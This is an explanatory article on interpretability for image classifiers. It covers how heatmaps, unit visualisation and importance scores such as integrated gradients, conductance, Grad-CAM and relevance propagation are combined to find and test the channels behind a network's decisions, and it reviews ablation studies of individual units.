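# From Whole-Network Attribution to the Behaviour of Individual Units in Vision Networks

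## What does a heatmap of a network's decision leave unanswered?

An image classifier is a program that gives a digital picture a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "Labrador retriever" or "sports car". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through long chains of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures rather than from a programmer's rules. The scores can be accurate even when the reasons for them are unclear. Interpretability researchers try to recover those reasons, often with a heatmap, or attribution map, which colours each part of a picture by its share of the credit for the decision. Other research studies the network's internal components rather than single decisions, to find out what kind of picture makes each component respond. Some researchers combine the two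 approaches by first finding the components that mattered to a decision, then studying what those components respond to.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour picture enters the network as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The early layers of a convolutional network process these numbers with filters, which are small grids of weights, often three pixels by three. The network places a filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and usually replaces a negative total with zero (the ReLU operation). The result is called an activation. Repeating this at each position produces a grid of activations, the filter's activation map, with high values wherever the patch fits the filter's pattern. A filter together with the values it produces is a channel. The next layer's filters run over these maps in the same way, across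 all channels at once, and pooling steps between layers shrink the grids.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer's output as a cube of activations. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel. In VGG-16, a much-studied network, the last of the 13 convolutional layers has 512 channels. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, that layer has 14 by 14 positions, so its cube holds 100,352 activations. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every output depends on every input, and the last of them gives one raw score, or logit, per class. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Early layers mostly respond to edges, while later ones respond to more complex shapes and parts of objects.

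Researchers who study a network piece by piece call each piece a unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines the term broadly, as a smaller part of a network that can have a meaning of its own. This includes a single neuron (one cell of the cube), a channel, a direction in the space of activations, and any function that turns the input into one number. Studies of convolutional networks usually treat the channel as the unit, as Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. A channel returns a grid of values, so any single number for its response to a picture, such as the highest value on its map or the average, is a summary.

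Each activation depends on a limited region of the picture, its receptive field. For a network with one path from input to output, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width of that region as

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filters in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride, the number of positions that a filter in layer $i$ moves at each step. Two layers of three-wide filters with a stride of 1 give a width of five pixels; if the first layer has a stride of 2, the width is seven. It reaches 212 pixels for VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50, a deeper network, which is more than the whole of a 224-pixel picture. Pixels near the centre count for far more than those at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional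 Neural Networks*, found that the influence follows a bell curve and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical region. So an activation map laid over the picture is a fair guide to where a unit responded, but a rough one.

Vision transformers are organised differently. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the picture into square patches and fed them to the network as a sequence, much as words are fed to a language model. Each layer holds a list of numbers, called a token, for every patch, and attention steps pass information between patches. The closest equivalent to a channel is the entry at one fixed position in every patch's token. It gives one number per patch, which together form a coarse activation map. According to *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), patch tokens keep their spatial information in every layer except the last attention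 block, and a unit's patch-by-patch activations behave essentially like a heatmap. The choice of entry matters, because standard visualisation methods gave uninterpretable results for keys, queries and values, the shorter lists that govern the exchange between patches.

### Dividing the credit among pixels

An attribution method divides the credit for one output among the pixels. A natural first attempt is to multiply each pixel's value by its gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when that value changes slightly. This can give no credit to an input that affects the output, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) showed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. As $x$ rises from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, so $x$ deserves the credit. But the function is flat above $x = 1$, so at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero and $x$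 gets no credit. The same problem arises when a class score has levelled off near its maximum.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of evidence (for pictures, usually a black image), and runs in a straight line to the actual picture, like a photograph fading in from black. For input value $i$ the credit is

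$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the output to explain, $x$ the picture, $x'$ the baseline, and $\alpha$ the fraction of the path covered. In the counterexample the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1, exactly the rise in the output. This holds in general: the credits of all inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property known as completeness. In practice a computer sums the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the path, which Sundararajan and colleagues found enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral.

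The choice of baseline affects the result. Because every credit includes the factor $x_i - x'_i$, a black pixel gets exactly zero under a black baseline, however much the decision depends on its being black. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that their method is the only one that satisfies certain natural conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point to later counterexamples to those uniqueness claims and prove four new characterisations to replace them. The formula itself remains valid, and applying it to internal units instead of pixels gives each unit an importance score.

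### What the map leaves out

Sometimes location is nearly all a reader needs. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The credit was concentrated on a few pixels that seem to be lesions, positive around the rims and negative inside. A specialist who sees that map knows what lies at those points. In most photographs, though, a small region has a colour, texture, outline and position relative to everything else, and a heatmap highlights the same region whichever of these the network used.

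A heatmap can be right about location but a poor guide to which features the network used, because it adds together the contributions of many channels. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example, using a picture of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The heatmap marks the bird's head, above all the black eye and a red stripe, but does not show whether colour or shape was decisive. According to the paper, maps for other birds also almost always point to the head or upper body. The researchers then divided the credit for the same decision among the channels of one layer. From example pictures, they judged that two important channels respond to red spots and black eyes, and two more to dots, which lie on the bird's torso. The dotted texture contributed most, although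 the heatmap had drawn attention to the head. The channel labels are the researchers' own reading of the example pictures, and this is only one bird.

The same group tested how well people can use such maps. They trained two classifiers, one of which relied on a thick black border around the picture, and asked participants to judge from an explanation whether the border had affected the prediction. Participants shown integrated-gradients heatmaps recognised the border's influence 53.7 per cent of the time when it existed and correctly ruled it out 49.7 per cent of the time when it did not. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. These participants were also the most confident in the study. With the researchers' own method, which adds heatmaps for single channels and example pictures, the figures were 89.1 and 72.6 per cent.

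That gap probably overstates how weak heatmaps are in general. A black border is an awkward test for integrated gradients if the baseline is also black, and Grad-CAM, a coarser heatmap method, scored 74.9 per cent on the first measure. It scored only 52.6 per cent on the second, so even its users could hardly tell when the border had not influenced the decision.

### Visualising units, with no decision in view

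The opposite approach is to start from a unit and find what kind of picture makes it respond. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, began with random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step until a chosen channel of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, responded strongly. Another method is to search a collection of photographs for those that activate the channel most. Either way, the result is a picture with recognisable content, such as a patch of fur or a ball.

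Such a picture is not tied to any particular decision. The unit may be inactive on a given photograph, or it may be active without affecting the class score. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) found that average activation was much worse at identifying the units that matter to a class than a measure of their influence on the output. Olah and a new co-author, Arvind Satyanarayan, acknowledged in the Google blog post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) that the 2017 visualisations did not show how neurons "actually connect to what the network does in practice".

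### One step after the other

A heatmap of a decision doesn't show what the network detected. Visualising a unit shows what that unit responds to, but not whether it contributed to the decision. The two-step procedure combines the two methods by first scoring units by how much each contributed to a given decision, then studying what the few highest-scoring units respond to across many pictures.

Leino and colleagues set out this order in February 2018. In one demonstration, they asked why VGG-16 labelled certain cars "sports car" and not "convertible". They ranked the channels of a middle layer by influence on the difference between the two class scores, then highlighted the pixels in each photograph that drove the top-ranked channel. In most of the photographs, these pixels were at the top of the car, where a hard-roofed car and a convertible differ. Because every photograph in the demonstration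 is of a car, the result cannot show whether the channel responds to car roofs, to roofs in general, or to any smooth curve against the sky.

The fullest early example came a month later, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* by Olah and colleagues, which is built around interactive diagrams of GoogLeNet. The opening diagram lets a reader compare two candidate classes for the same picture, using the channels of one middle layer. Each channel is shown as a synthetic picture of what activates it, so the reader sees a floppy ear instead of a channel number. Attribution to the output is used to select the channels that matter to the two classes. The reader can move the cursor over any of these channels to see a heatmap of where in the picture it was active. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, the diagrams show that floppy-ear channels respond and how far this supports the label.

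Olah and colleagues warn that every way of summarising the cube of activations loses information. A heatmap adds up contributions over all channels at each position, and a channel score adds them up over all positions. For example, a layer might have two positions, left and right, and two channels, ear and fur. If the ear channel contributes 1 on the left and the fur channel contributes 1 on the right, the heatmap shows 1 at each position and each channel scores 1. Both summaries would be the same if the two channels swapped sides. Contributions can also cancel, so a channel that adds 3 to the class score at one position and subtracts 3 at another scores zero.

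Keeping every cell separate would avoid the loss, but a reader would face tens of thousands of numbers. Olah and colleagues compromise by gathering cells that act together into a handful of groups, but each picture needs its own groups. Describing channels in words also loses information. GoogLeNet has several channels that respond to floppy ears, and they differ in how much the ears droop, how long they are and what surrounds them.

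The article demonstrates its interfaces more than it tests them, and it calls them speculative. It uses GoogLeNet because that network's neurons seemed unusually meaningful, which makes it a favourable case. The article also names the two assumptions its approach depends on: that a neuron keeps a fairly consistent meaning from one picture to the next, and that attribution can be trusted.

### Three questions that look alike

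| Question | Source of the answer | What the answer covers | In the Labrador example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where in this picture is the evidence? | Attribution to pixels | One picture and one class | The side of the head |
| Which units contributed to this decision? | Attribution to units | One decision, or an average over many | A floppy-ear channel |
| What does this unit respond to in general? | Its responses across many pictures | The unit, whatever the class | Ears of a certain droop and length, and perhaps other things |

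An activation map laid over a photograph shows only where a channel was active. It looks just like an attribution map, so it is easy to mistake for an answer to any of the three questions. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels of a VGG-16 network that all respond to buttons and keys. All four were active on a picture of a remote control, but the two channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", the channel for keyboard layouts counted against it, and the fourth made no difference.

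A unit's part in one decision also does not determine what it responds to in other images. In an earlier layer, the same authors found a channel that supported the label "safe" by responding to the lettering of a watermark. That channel also responds to whiskers in pictures of pumas.

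## How is a unit's importance to a decision scored?

Channels that respond to the same object can count for a label, against it or not at all. To tell such channels apart, researchers compute an importance score, which measures how much a unit contributes to a chosen output. They then rank the units and keep the top few. Several scores are in common use, and they can differ in size and even in sign on a network small enough to work through by hand. In the formulas that follow, $F$ is the output to explain, usually the logit of one class, and $y$ is the unit's activation.

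### Activation, gradient and their product

The activation itself is the score that takes the least computation. For a channel, this usually means the sum, average or maximum of its activation map. But it doesn't account for what the later layers do with the activation. Suppose that channel A has an activation of 10 and feeds the class score through a weight of −2, while channel B has an activation of 3 and a weight of 5. A lowers the class score by 20 and B raises it by 15. Ranking by activation puts A first without showing that A lowers the score.

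The gradient of the output with respect to the activation, $\partial F/\partial y$, supplies the missing information. Multiplying the two gives the score known as gradient times activation:

$$y \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}$$

In the example it gives −20 for A and 15 for B, which is exact because the example is linear. In a real network, the gradient is valid only near the current activation and may be quite different at half that value.

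Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the gradient without the activation. To weight channel $k$ for class $c$, they average the gradient over all $Z$ positions of the channel's map $A^k$:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The Grad-CAM heatmap is the sum of the channels' activation maps, each multiplied by its $\alpha$, with negative totals set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as the importance of a channel, but it is a rate of change, so a channel with zero activation on the picture can still have a large $\alpha$. They multiply by the activation only when they build the heatmap.

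Networks such as ResNet-50 average each final channel over all positions and feed the averages to one linear layer. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that in this design $\alpha$ equals the fixed weight between channel and class, up to a constant. Ranking the final channels by $\alpha$ therefore gives the same list for every picture. To find which channels contributed to a particular decision, a researcher has to multiply each channel's $\alpha$ by its average activation on that picture.

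In a later version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues paired these weights with names for the channels, an early, compact form of the two-step procedure. They took a VGG-16 network trained to recognise scenes, sorted the channels of its last convolutional layer by $\alpha$, and kept the five highest and the five lowest. The names came from an automatic method that compares a unit's activation map with labelled regions in pictures. For "bookstore", the highest channels had names such as book and shelf, and the lowest had sky, road, water and car. In one failure, the network labelled a picture "elevator door" and the heatmap correctly covered the door. But the explanation in words left out the channels that detect doors, because they did not match the labelled regions closely enough to receive a name.

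They interpret a strongly negative weight to mean that the concept's absence raises the class score. This is true of the network, but if the sky channel was inactive in the bookstore picture, it did not lower the score there, and we cannot tell from $\alpha$ whether it did.

### Credit along a path

Leino and colleagues also start from the gradient, but average it over pictures. They cut the network $f$ at a chosen layer into two functions: $h$ turns the picture into that layer's activations $z$, and $g$ turns those activations into the output. The internal influence of unit $j$ is

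$$\chi_j(f,P) = \int \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{h(x)} P(x)\,dx$$

where the distribution $P$ sets how much each picture counts. If $P$ covers a single picture, the influence is simply the gradient there. It can also cover all pictures of a class, a whole dataset, or the series of faded versions between a black image and one photograph, which makes the measure similar to integrated gradients.

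Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, instead measure how much of the integrated-gradients credit passes through a unit. They call this its conductance:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The symbols $x$, $x'$ and $\alpha$ mean the same as in integrated gradients, and both gradients are taken at point $\alpha$ on the path. The product of the gradients comes from the chain rule: a pixel changes the unit, and the unit changes the output. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that conductance is the same as integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, which gives a simpler form:

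$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Conductance is calculated by fading the picture in from the baseline, multiplying each small change in the unit's activation by the gradient at that point, and adding up the products. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) explains that the picture follows a straight line, while the layer's activations follow the path that the earlier part of the network produces from that line, and conductance is summed along this second path. A channel's conductance is the sum over its positions. All the conductances within one layer add up to the change in output between baseline and picture, which is the same completeness property that integrated gradients has for pixels.

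Three toy networks, each with one hidden unit and a baseline of 0, show how the scores differ. They are from Dhamdhere and colleagues, with two small errors corrected. The paper prints max instead of min in the first network, and it sets the second network's input just below 1, although the problem appears just above 1.

| Network | Input | Activation | Gradient times activation | Influence along the path | Conductance | Change in output |
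|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y = 2x$, output $\min(y, 1)$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $y = x$, output $\max(y-1, 0)$ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $y = -x$, output $y$ | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The output of the network with $\min(y, 1)$ stops rising halfway along the path, which is the same problem that integrated gradients solves for pixels. Gradient times activation gives the unit no credit, while conductance includes the output's rise from 0 to 1 and gives the unit a credit of 1.

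With $\max(y-1, 0)$, the error is in the opposite direction. The output stays at zero until the unit passes 1, so only the last 0.1 of the unit's rise changes the output, and conductance is 0.1. Gradient times activation applies the final gradient of 1 to the whole rise from zero and gives 1.1, eleven times the output.

With $y = -x$, raising the unit would raise the output at a rate of 1, so its influence is +1. But on this input the unit fell from 0 to −1 and the output fell too, so its conductance is −1. Dhamdhere and colleagues call the positive sign undesirable. Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures sensitivity, while conductance measures a share of the output, and they see no reason for sensitivities to add up to the output. They also object to attribution methods that use a baseline, because networks behave unpredictably on inputs unlike real pictures. Half-faded photographs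 may well be such inputs. But a researcher who wants to select the units that contributed to a decision needs the size and sign of each contribution, and a gradient alone does not provide them.

### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs no path of faded pictures. It starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer before, then divides each unit's share again, down to the pixels. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds unit $j$ through weight $w_{ij}$, it supplies $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ of the total $z_j$, and it receives the same proportion of unit $j$'s relevance $R_j$:

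$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

Suppose an ear channel with activation 2 and weight 3 contributes 6 to a class score, and a fur channel with activation 1 and weight −2 contributes −2, so the score is 4. The ear channel receives $6/4 \times 4 = 6$ and the fur channel receives $-2/4 \times 4 = -2$, which add up to the score. Achtibat and colleagues sum these values over all positions of a channel to get its relevance, then rank the channels in a layer by their relevance to the prediction. One backward pass computes the values for every layer.

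They can also restrict the sum to one region of the picture. For a picture of a safe, they ranked channels by their relevance inside the band that contains the lettering, and so found the channel that responds to watermarks. The sign of a channel's relevance depends on the class. On a picture of a laptop, the keyboard-layout channel that had counted against "remote control" counted in favour of "laptop", and the round-button channels counted against it.

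In a network of ReLU units, the basic rule gives the same result as gradient times activation. An active unit's output equals its total input, so the division by $z_j$ cancels and leaves the activation multiplied by the weights on the way to the output. The basic rule therefore fails on the first two toy networks in the same way. Practitioners often use modified rules that vary from layer to layer. This changes the scores, so a reader needs to know which rules produced them.

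### Which layer, and which output?

Even with a fixed formula, the ranking depends on which layer the researcher scores. Conductances in each layer add up to the same total, so a floppy-ear channel in a middle layer and a dog's-head channel in a later one may receive much of the same credit, and adding scores across layers counts that credit more than once. The choice of layer also affects what kind of unit ranks highest. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer as a compromise between meaningful content and spatial detail, and report that their heatmaps get steadily worse in earlier layers. Dhamdhere and colleagues scored nine blocks of GoogLeNet and found some channels that mattered across pictures with different labels, including one in an early block that highlights glare and one in a middle block that highlights red regions.

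The output can be a probability, a logit or a comparison. Probabilities level off, so when a network is 99.9 per cent certain, even a large shift in the logit hardly changes the probability, and every unit's gradient is close to zero. Grad-CAM and the conductance tests both use the logit for this stage of the network.

A unit's importance can depend on whether it is measured for a single class score or for the difference between two. Suppose that a wheel channel adds 2 to the logit of "sports car" and 2 to that of "convertible", while a roof channel adds 1 to "sports car" and subtracts 1 from "convertible". The wheel channel scores higher for "sports car" alone, by 2 to 1, but for "sports car" minus "convertible" it scores 0 and the roof channel scores 2. Leino and colleagues saw this reversal in VGG-16. When they ranked channels for "sports car" alone, the pixels behind the top two lay on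 a wheel and the side of the car. The hard top became prominent only when they ranked channels for the comparison with "convertible".

In a transformer, the change in a logit can be a misleading measure of a unit's importance. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) tests groups of units by switching them off, and measures the drop in logits for convolutional networks but the drop in accuracy for vision transformers. The paper explains that layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each token, can hide a change in the logits that still affects the decision. But accuracy has to be measured over many pictures, so it cannot score units for a single picture.

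### How the scores fared on GoogLeNet

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each of 100 pictures, they ablated the ten channels with the highest conductance one at a time and recorded how far the logit of the predicted class fell. They repeated the test with the other scores. The correlation between a channel's score and the fall in the logit was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance, 0.487 for internal influence and 0.07 for activation.

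They argue that this test favours gradient times activation. Ablating one channel sets its activation to zero and leaves the other channels in its layer unchanged. Gradient times activation estimates the effect of exactly this change, assuming that the gradient stays constant as the activation falls. Conductance measures the effect of a different change, in which the whole image fades in and every unit changes at once. Its lower correlation is therefore weak evidence against it. But a researcher who wants to know what removing one channel would do has good reason to prefer gradient times activation, which predicts this best and takes less computation. The design of the test does less to explain the near-zero correlation for activation.

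Next they removed channels in order of conductance and counted how many removals it took before the network's prediction changed. The average was 3.7 out of 5,484 channels. Only three of the 100 pictures needed more than ten removals, and the maximum was 16. When they ranked channels by internal influence instead, removing the top ten changed the prediction on only five pictures. A likely reason is that influence leaves out the activation, so some of the highest-ranked channels may have been barely active. The comparison did not include gradient times activation, the closest competing method.

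For the last test, which concerned whole classes, Dhamdhere and colleagues chose four sets of five ImageNet labels: dog breeds, water vessels and two random sets. They ranked channels by their combined scores on 30 training pictures per label, kept the best few, and trained a simple linear classifier on those channels alone. The table gives the classifier's accuracy over all four sets, where guessing would score 20 per cent.

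| Score used to select channels | 5 channels | 10 channels | 15 channels | 20 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.52 | 48.51 | 55.81 | 60.45 |
| Internal influence | 48.50 | 62.23 | 71.37 | 72.50 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.94 | 76.01 | 79.74 | 84.39 |
| Conductance | 68.85 | 81.58 | 85.99 | 87.79 |

Conductance has a clear lead with five channels, but with twenty its lead over gradient times activation is only 3.4 points. On water vessels with 15 channels, internal influence was slightly ahead of conductance, at 71.95 against 70.73. There are about 20 test pictures per label, so a gap that small within one set amounts to a single picture. A more basic limit of the test is that a channel can predict a class well without affecting the network's decision, because the new classifier doesn't have to use the channel the way the network does.

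Dhamdhere and colleagues limited the ablation test to 100 pictures because their implementation of conductance did not scale well. Shrikumar and colleagues found a simpler form of conductance that standard gradient tools can compute, which removes most of that difficulty. They also tried DeepLIFT, a faster method that compares activations with those on a reference input. It performed strongly but lacks some of the theoretical properties of conductance.

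### One picture or a whole class

For the removal count, the researchers ranked channels separately on each picture, but for the classifier test they combined scores over many pictures of a class. The same formula can produce quite different lists in the two cases. For example, across ten pictures of Labradors, a collar channel might add 5 to the logit on the one picture that shows a collar and nothing on the rest, while an ear channel adds 1 on all ten. The collar channel ranks first on the picture with the collar, but averaged over the class it scores 0.5 and the ear channel scores 1. The collar channel is therefore more useful for explaining that one decision, while the ear channel is a better place to start when studying how the network recognises Labradors.

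Leino and colleagues compared two ways of ranking units by influence, one computed for each picture separately and the other averaged over the picture's class. In the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, they switched off units in order of influence and tracked the output for the predicted class. Over five randomly chosen ImageNet classes, the output fell almost as fast with the class ranking as with the individual ones. When they repeated the test with pixels, the individual rankings had a larger advantage, as one would expect when the object sits in a different place in each picture.

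They conclude that units which matter to a class on average also tend to contribute consistently across its pictures. That seems reasonable for this layer, which is close to the output and has 4,096 units. But if many units contribute to the output, two rankings can lower it equally fast even when they place different units at the top. The result is also weak evidence about convolutional layers, where a channel for a collar or a watermark may matter in only a few pictures.

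To test the class rankings further, Leino and colleagues built class "experts". For each class, they kept the units with the strongest positive and strongest negative influence and set the rest of the layer to zero. The network then only had to decide whether a picture belonged to the class. They compared recall, the share of the class's pictures that the network recognised. For chainsaws, recall was .14 with the full network, .71 with an expert chosen by influence and .21 with one chosen by average activation. The order was the same in all five classes they tried, with smaller gaps for park benches (.52, .71 and .63). Precision, the share of positive answers that were correct, was 1.0 throughout, so the experts' higher recall did not come with false positives.

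The best experts used less than a quarter of the layer, and some matched the full network with only 1 per cent of the units. Experts chosen by activation needed at least half of the units to match it, and near 1 per cent they recognised nothing. The comparison with the full network favours the experts, because Leino and colleagues tried many sizes for each expert and kept the one with the best recall. The full network had no size to tune, and it had to separate 1,000 classes. The comparison between influence and activation is fairer, and its gap for chainsaws is still .50.

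A ranking can also use the size of a unit's weights, without any images. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) finds that weight size is only loosely related to importance. Neurons with the largest weights have the most effect when ablated one at a time, but large groups of neurons with small weights together make a growing contribution. The paper describes its rankings as most reliable for LeNet, a small network, because removing a single weight from a ResNet changes accuracy by little more than noise.

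### Scores for transformers

Recent work applies these ideas to transformers, usually to the units inside the MLP blocks, which are small two-layer networks that process each token separately. *ReMem* (2025) selects the ten neurons in an upper MLP block that most influence a vision transformer's outputs and visualises each one. The paper suggests that a single neuron may encode enough information to recognise a group of similar classes.

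*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of pruning in vision transformers, selects units for whole classes. For each class $c$ it takes the 50 units in the last block with the highest value of

$$\left|\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_u}\,(h_u - \bar{h}_u)\right|$$

where $z_c$ is the class logit, $h_u$ the unit's activation and $\bar{h}_u$ its mean. This method, attribution patching, is a variant of gradient times activation that estimates the effect of setting the unit to its mean instead of to zero. The difference can be large. If a unit has an activation of 5 on every picture and a gradient of 1, gradient times activation gives it 5, but attribution patching gives it 0, because the unit does nothing on this picture that it does not do on all the others. Taking the absolute value keeps units that suppress the class as well as those that support it. The study then does the second step of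 the procedure numerically, measuring how well each selected unit separates its class from other pictures and how many classes it responds to.

*From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) proposes a more elaborate scoring method, HONES, for vision-language models, which take a picture and a text instruction and answer in words. In these models, attention heads move information between tokens, and neurons in the MLP blocks add to a running total from which the model predicts the next word. Wang and colleagues argue that a neuron's score should depend on the heads that bring it the relevant information.

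It begins by finding the heads that matter to a task, such as answering questions about pictures. For each head, it replaces the head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measures how far performance falls. It then calculates how much each neuron pushes the model towards the correct answer, by multiplying the neuron's activation by the match between its output weights and the vector that represents the answer. Call this contribution $c$. The importance of the neuron is the average fall in $c$ when an important head $h$ is replaced:

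$$I = \sum_{h} w_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; c - c^{(h)})\big]$$

where $c^{(h)}$ is the contribution after the replacement, $w_h$ is the head's share of the total head importance, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples. A neuron that contributes 3 normally and 1 without the head scores 2 for that head. One that contributes 4 either way scores 0, despite its larger direct effect.

Wang and colleagues tested HONES on two open models of about 7 billion parameters each, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, using 7,000 pictures to find neurons and 3,000 others for testing. They switched off the top 1 per cent of neurons and measured the relative loss in performance. On questions about pictures, switching off the neurons chosen by HONES caused a loss of 27.3 per cent for LLaVA and 36.5 per cent for Qwen. The losses were 6.8 and 22.1 per cent for neurons chosen by average activation, 20.8 and 24.5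 per cent for those chosen by a gradient-based method, and 0.9 and 2.5 per cent for random neurons. Without the head step, the losses for HONES were only 10.2 and 11.0 per cent, so most of its advantage comes from the heads.

The results for reading text in pictures are less reliable. Each of the three activation-based methods has the same loss for both models, to two decimal places (10.40, 15.50 and −1.87 per cent). Two different models would hardly match this closely by chance, so a copying error seems likely. Such an error would also affect the averages over all four tasks, but not the figures for questions about pictures.

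HONES has narrower use for studying vision networks than its results suggest. It scores neurons in the language model, which receives the picture only after a separate vision network has processed it. It ranks those neurons for a whole task, averaging over thousands of examples. Because the score measures support for the correct answer, it does not explain the model's answer when that answer is wrong.

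## What happens when the selected units are removed?

An importance score predicts how much a unit contributes to the network's output. Ablation tests that prediction by switching the unit off and measuring what changes. The result depends heavily on which measure is used. Removing one unit can leave a network's overall accuracy almost unchanged but severely reduce its accuracy on one kind of scene. A dispute over whether single units are worth studying was largely about this difference.

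### One unit, two measures of damage

To ablate a channel, a researcher fixes its output at a constant, usually zero, at every position of every picture. The researcher leaves the other weights unchanged, because retraining the network would let other units compensate for the loss. The researcher then runs labelled pictures not used in training through both the intact and the altered network and compares the results.

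Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, make this comparison in two ways. The overall accuracy drop is the loss over all pictures, and the class accuracy drop is the loss on the pictures of one class. If there are $C$ classes with equally many test pictures, the first is the average of the second:

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Delta_c$$

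If removing a unit cut accuracy on one of 365 classes from 100 per cent to zero, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.27 percentage points. Gains in other classes can also offset losses in the average. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on a few classes rose slightly after an ablation, though these classes had no obvious connection with the unit.

### The dispute over class-selective units

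Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than the rest. They measured class selectivity with an index adapted from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the other classes. A channel that averages 6 on bedrooms and 2 on everything else scores 4/8, or 0.5. A score of 0 means the unit responds equally to all classes, and a score of 1 means it responds to only one.

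One study removed units one at a time from three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. It compared each unit's selectivity with how much removing the unit increased the test loss, a measure of error over all classes. The correlation was 0.095 for the digit network. For the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do somewhat less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective channels also did no more harm than removing others.

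Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or searching for the image that activates a unit most, "may be misleading". They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features, and could not say whether the result would hold for features. The distinction matters for the two-step procedure because a channel that responds only to fur is active on dozens of animal classes, so its class selectivity index is low even though it detects one thing.

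Zhou and colleagues replied within months. In an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs in 365 classes, they removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

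The damage from removing the bed unit was concentrated in two classes. The overall drop of 0.2 points is a net loss of 73 points when summed over all 365 classes. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of those points, or about half, though this share is approximate because the figures are rounded.

The worst-hit of 365 classes will show some damage by chance, so the result needs a control. Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated a layer's activations so that each new direction mixed all the units. They then set one of these directions to zero and undid the rotation. Removing a single unit hurt its worst-hit class more than removing a random mixture did, but the two had nearly the same effect on overall accuracy.

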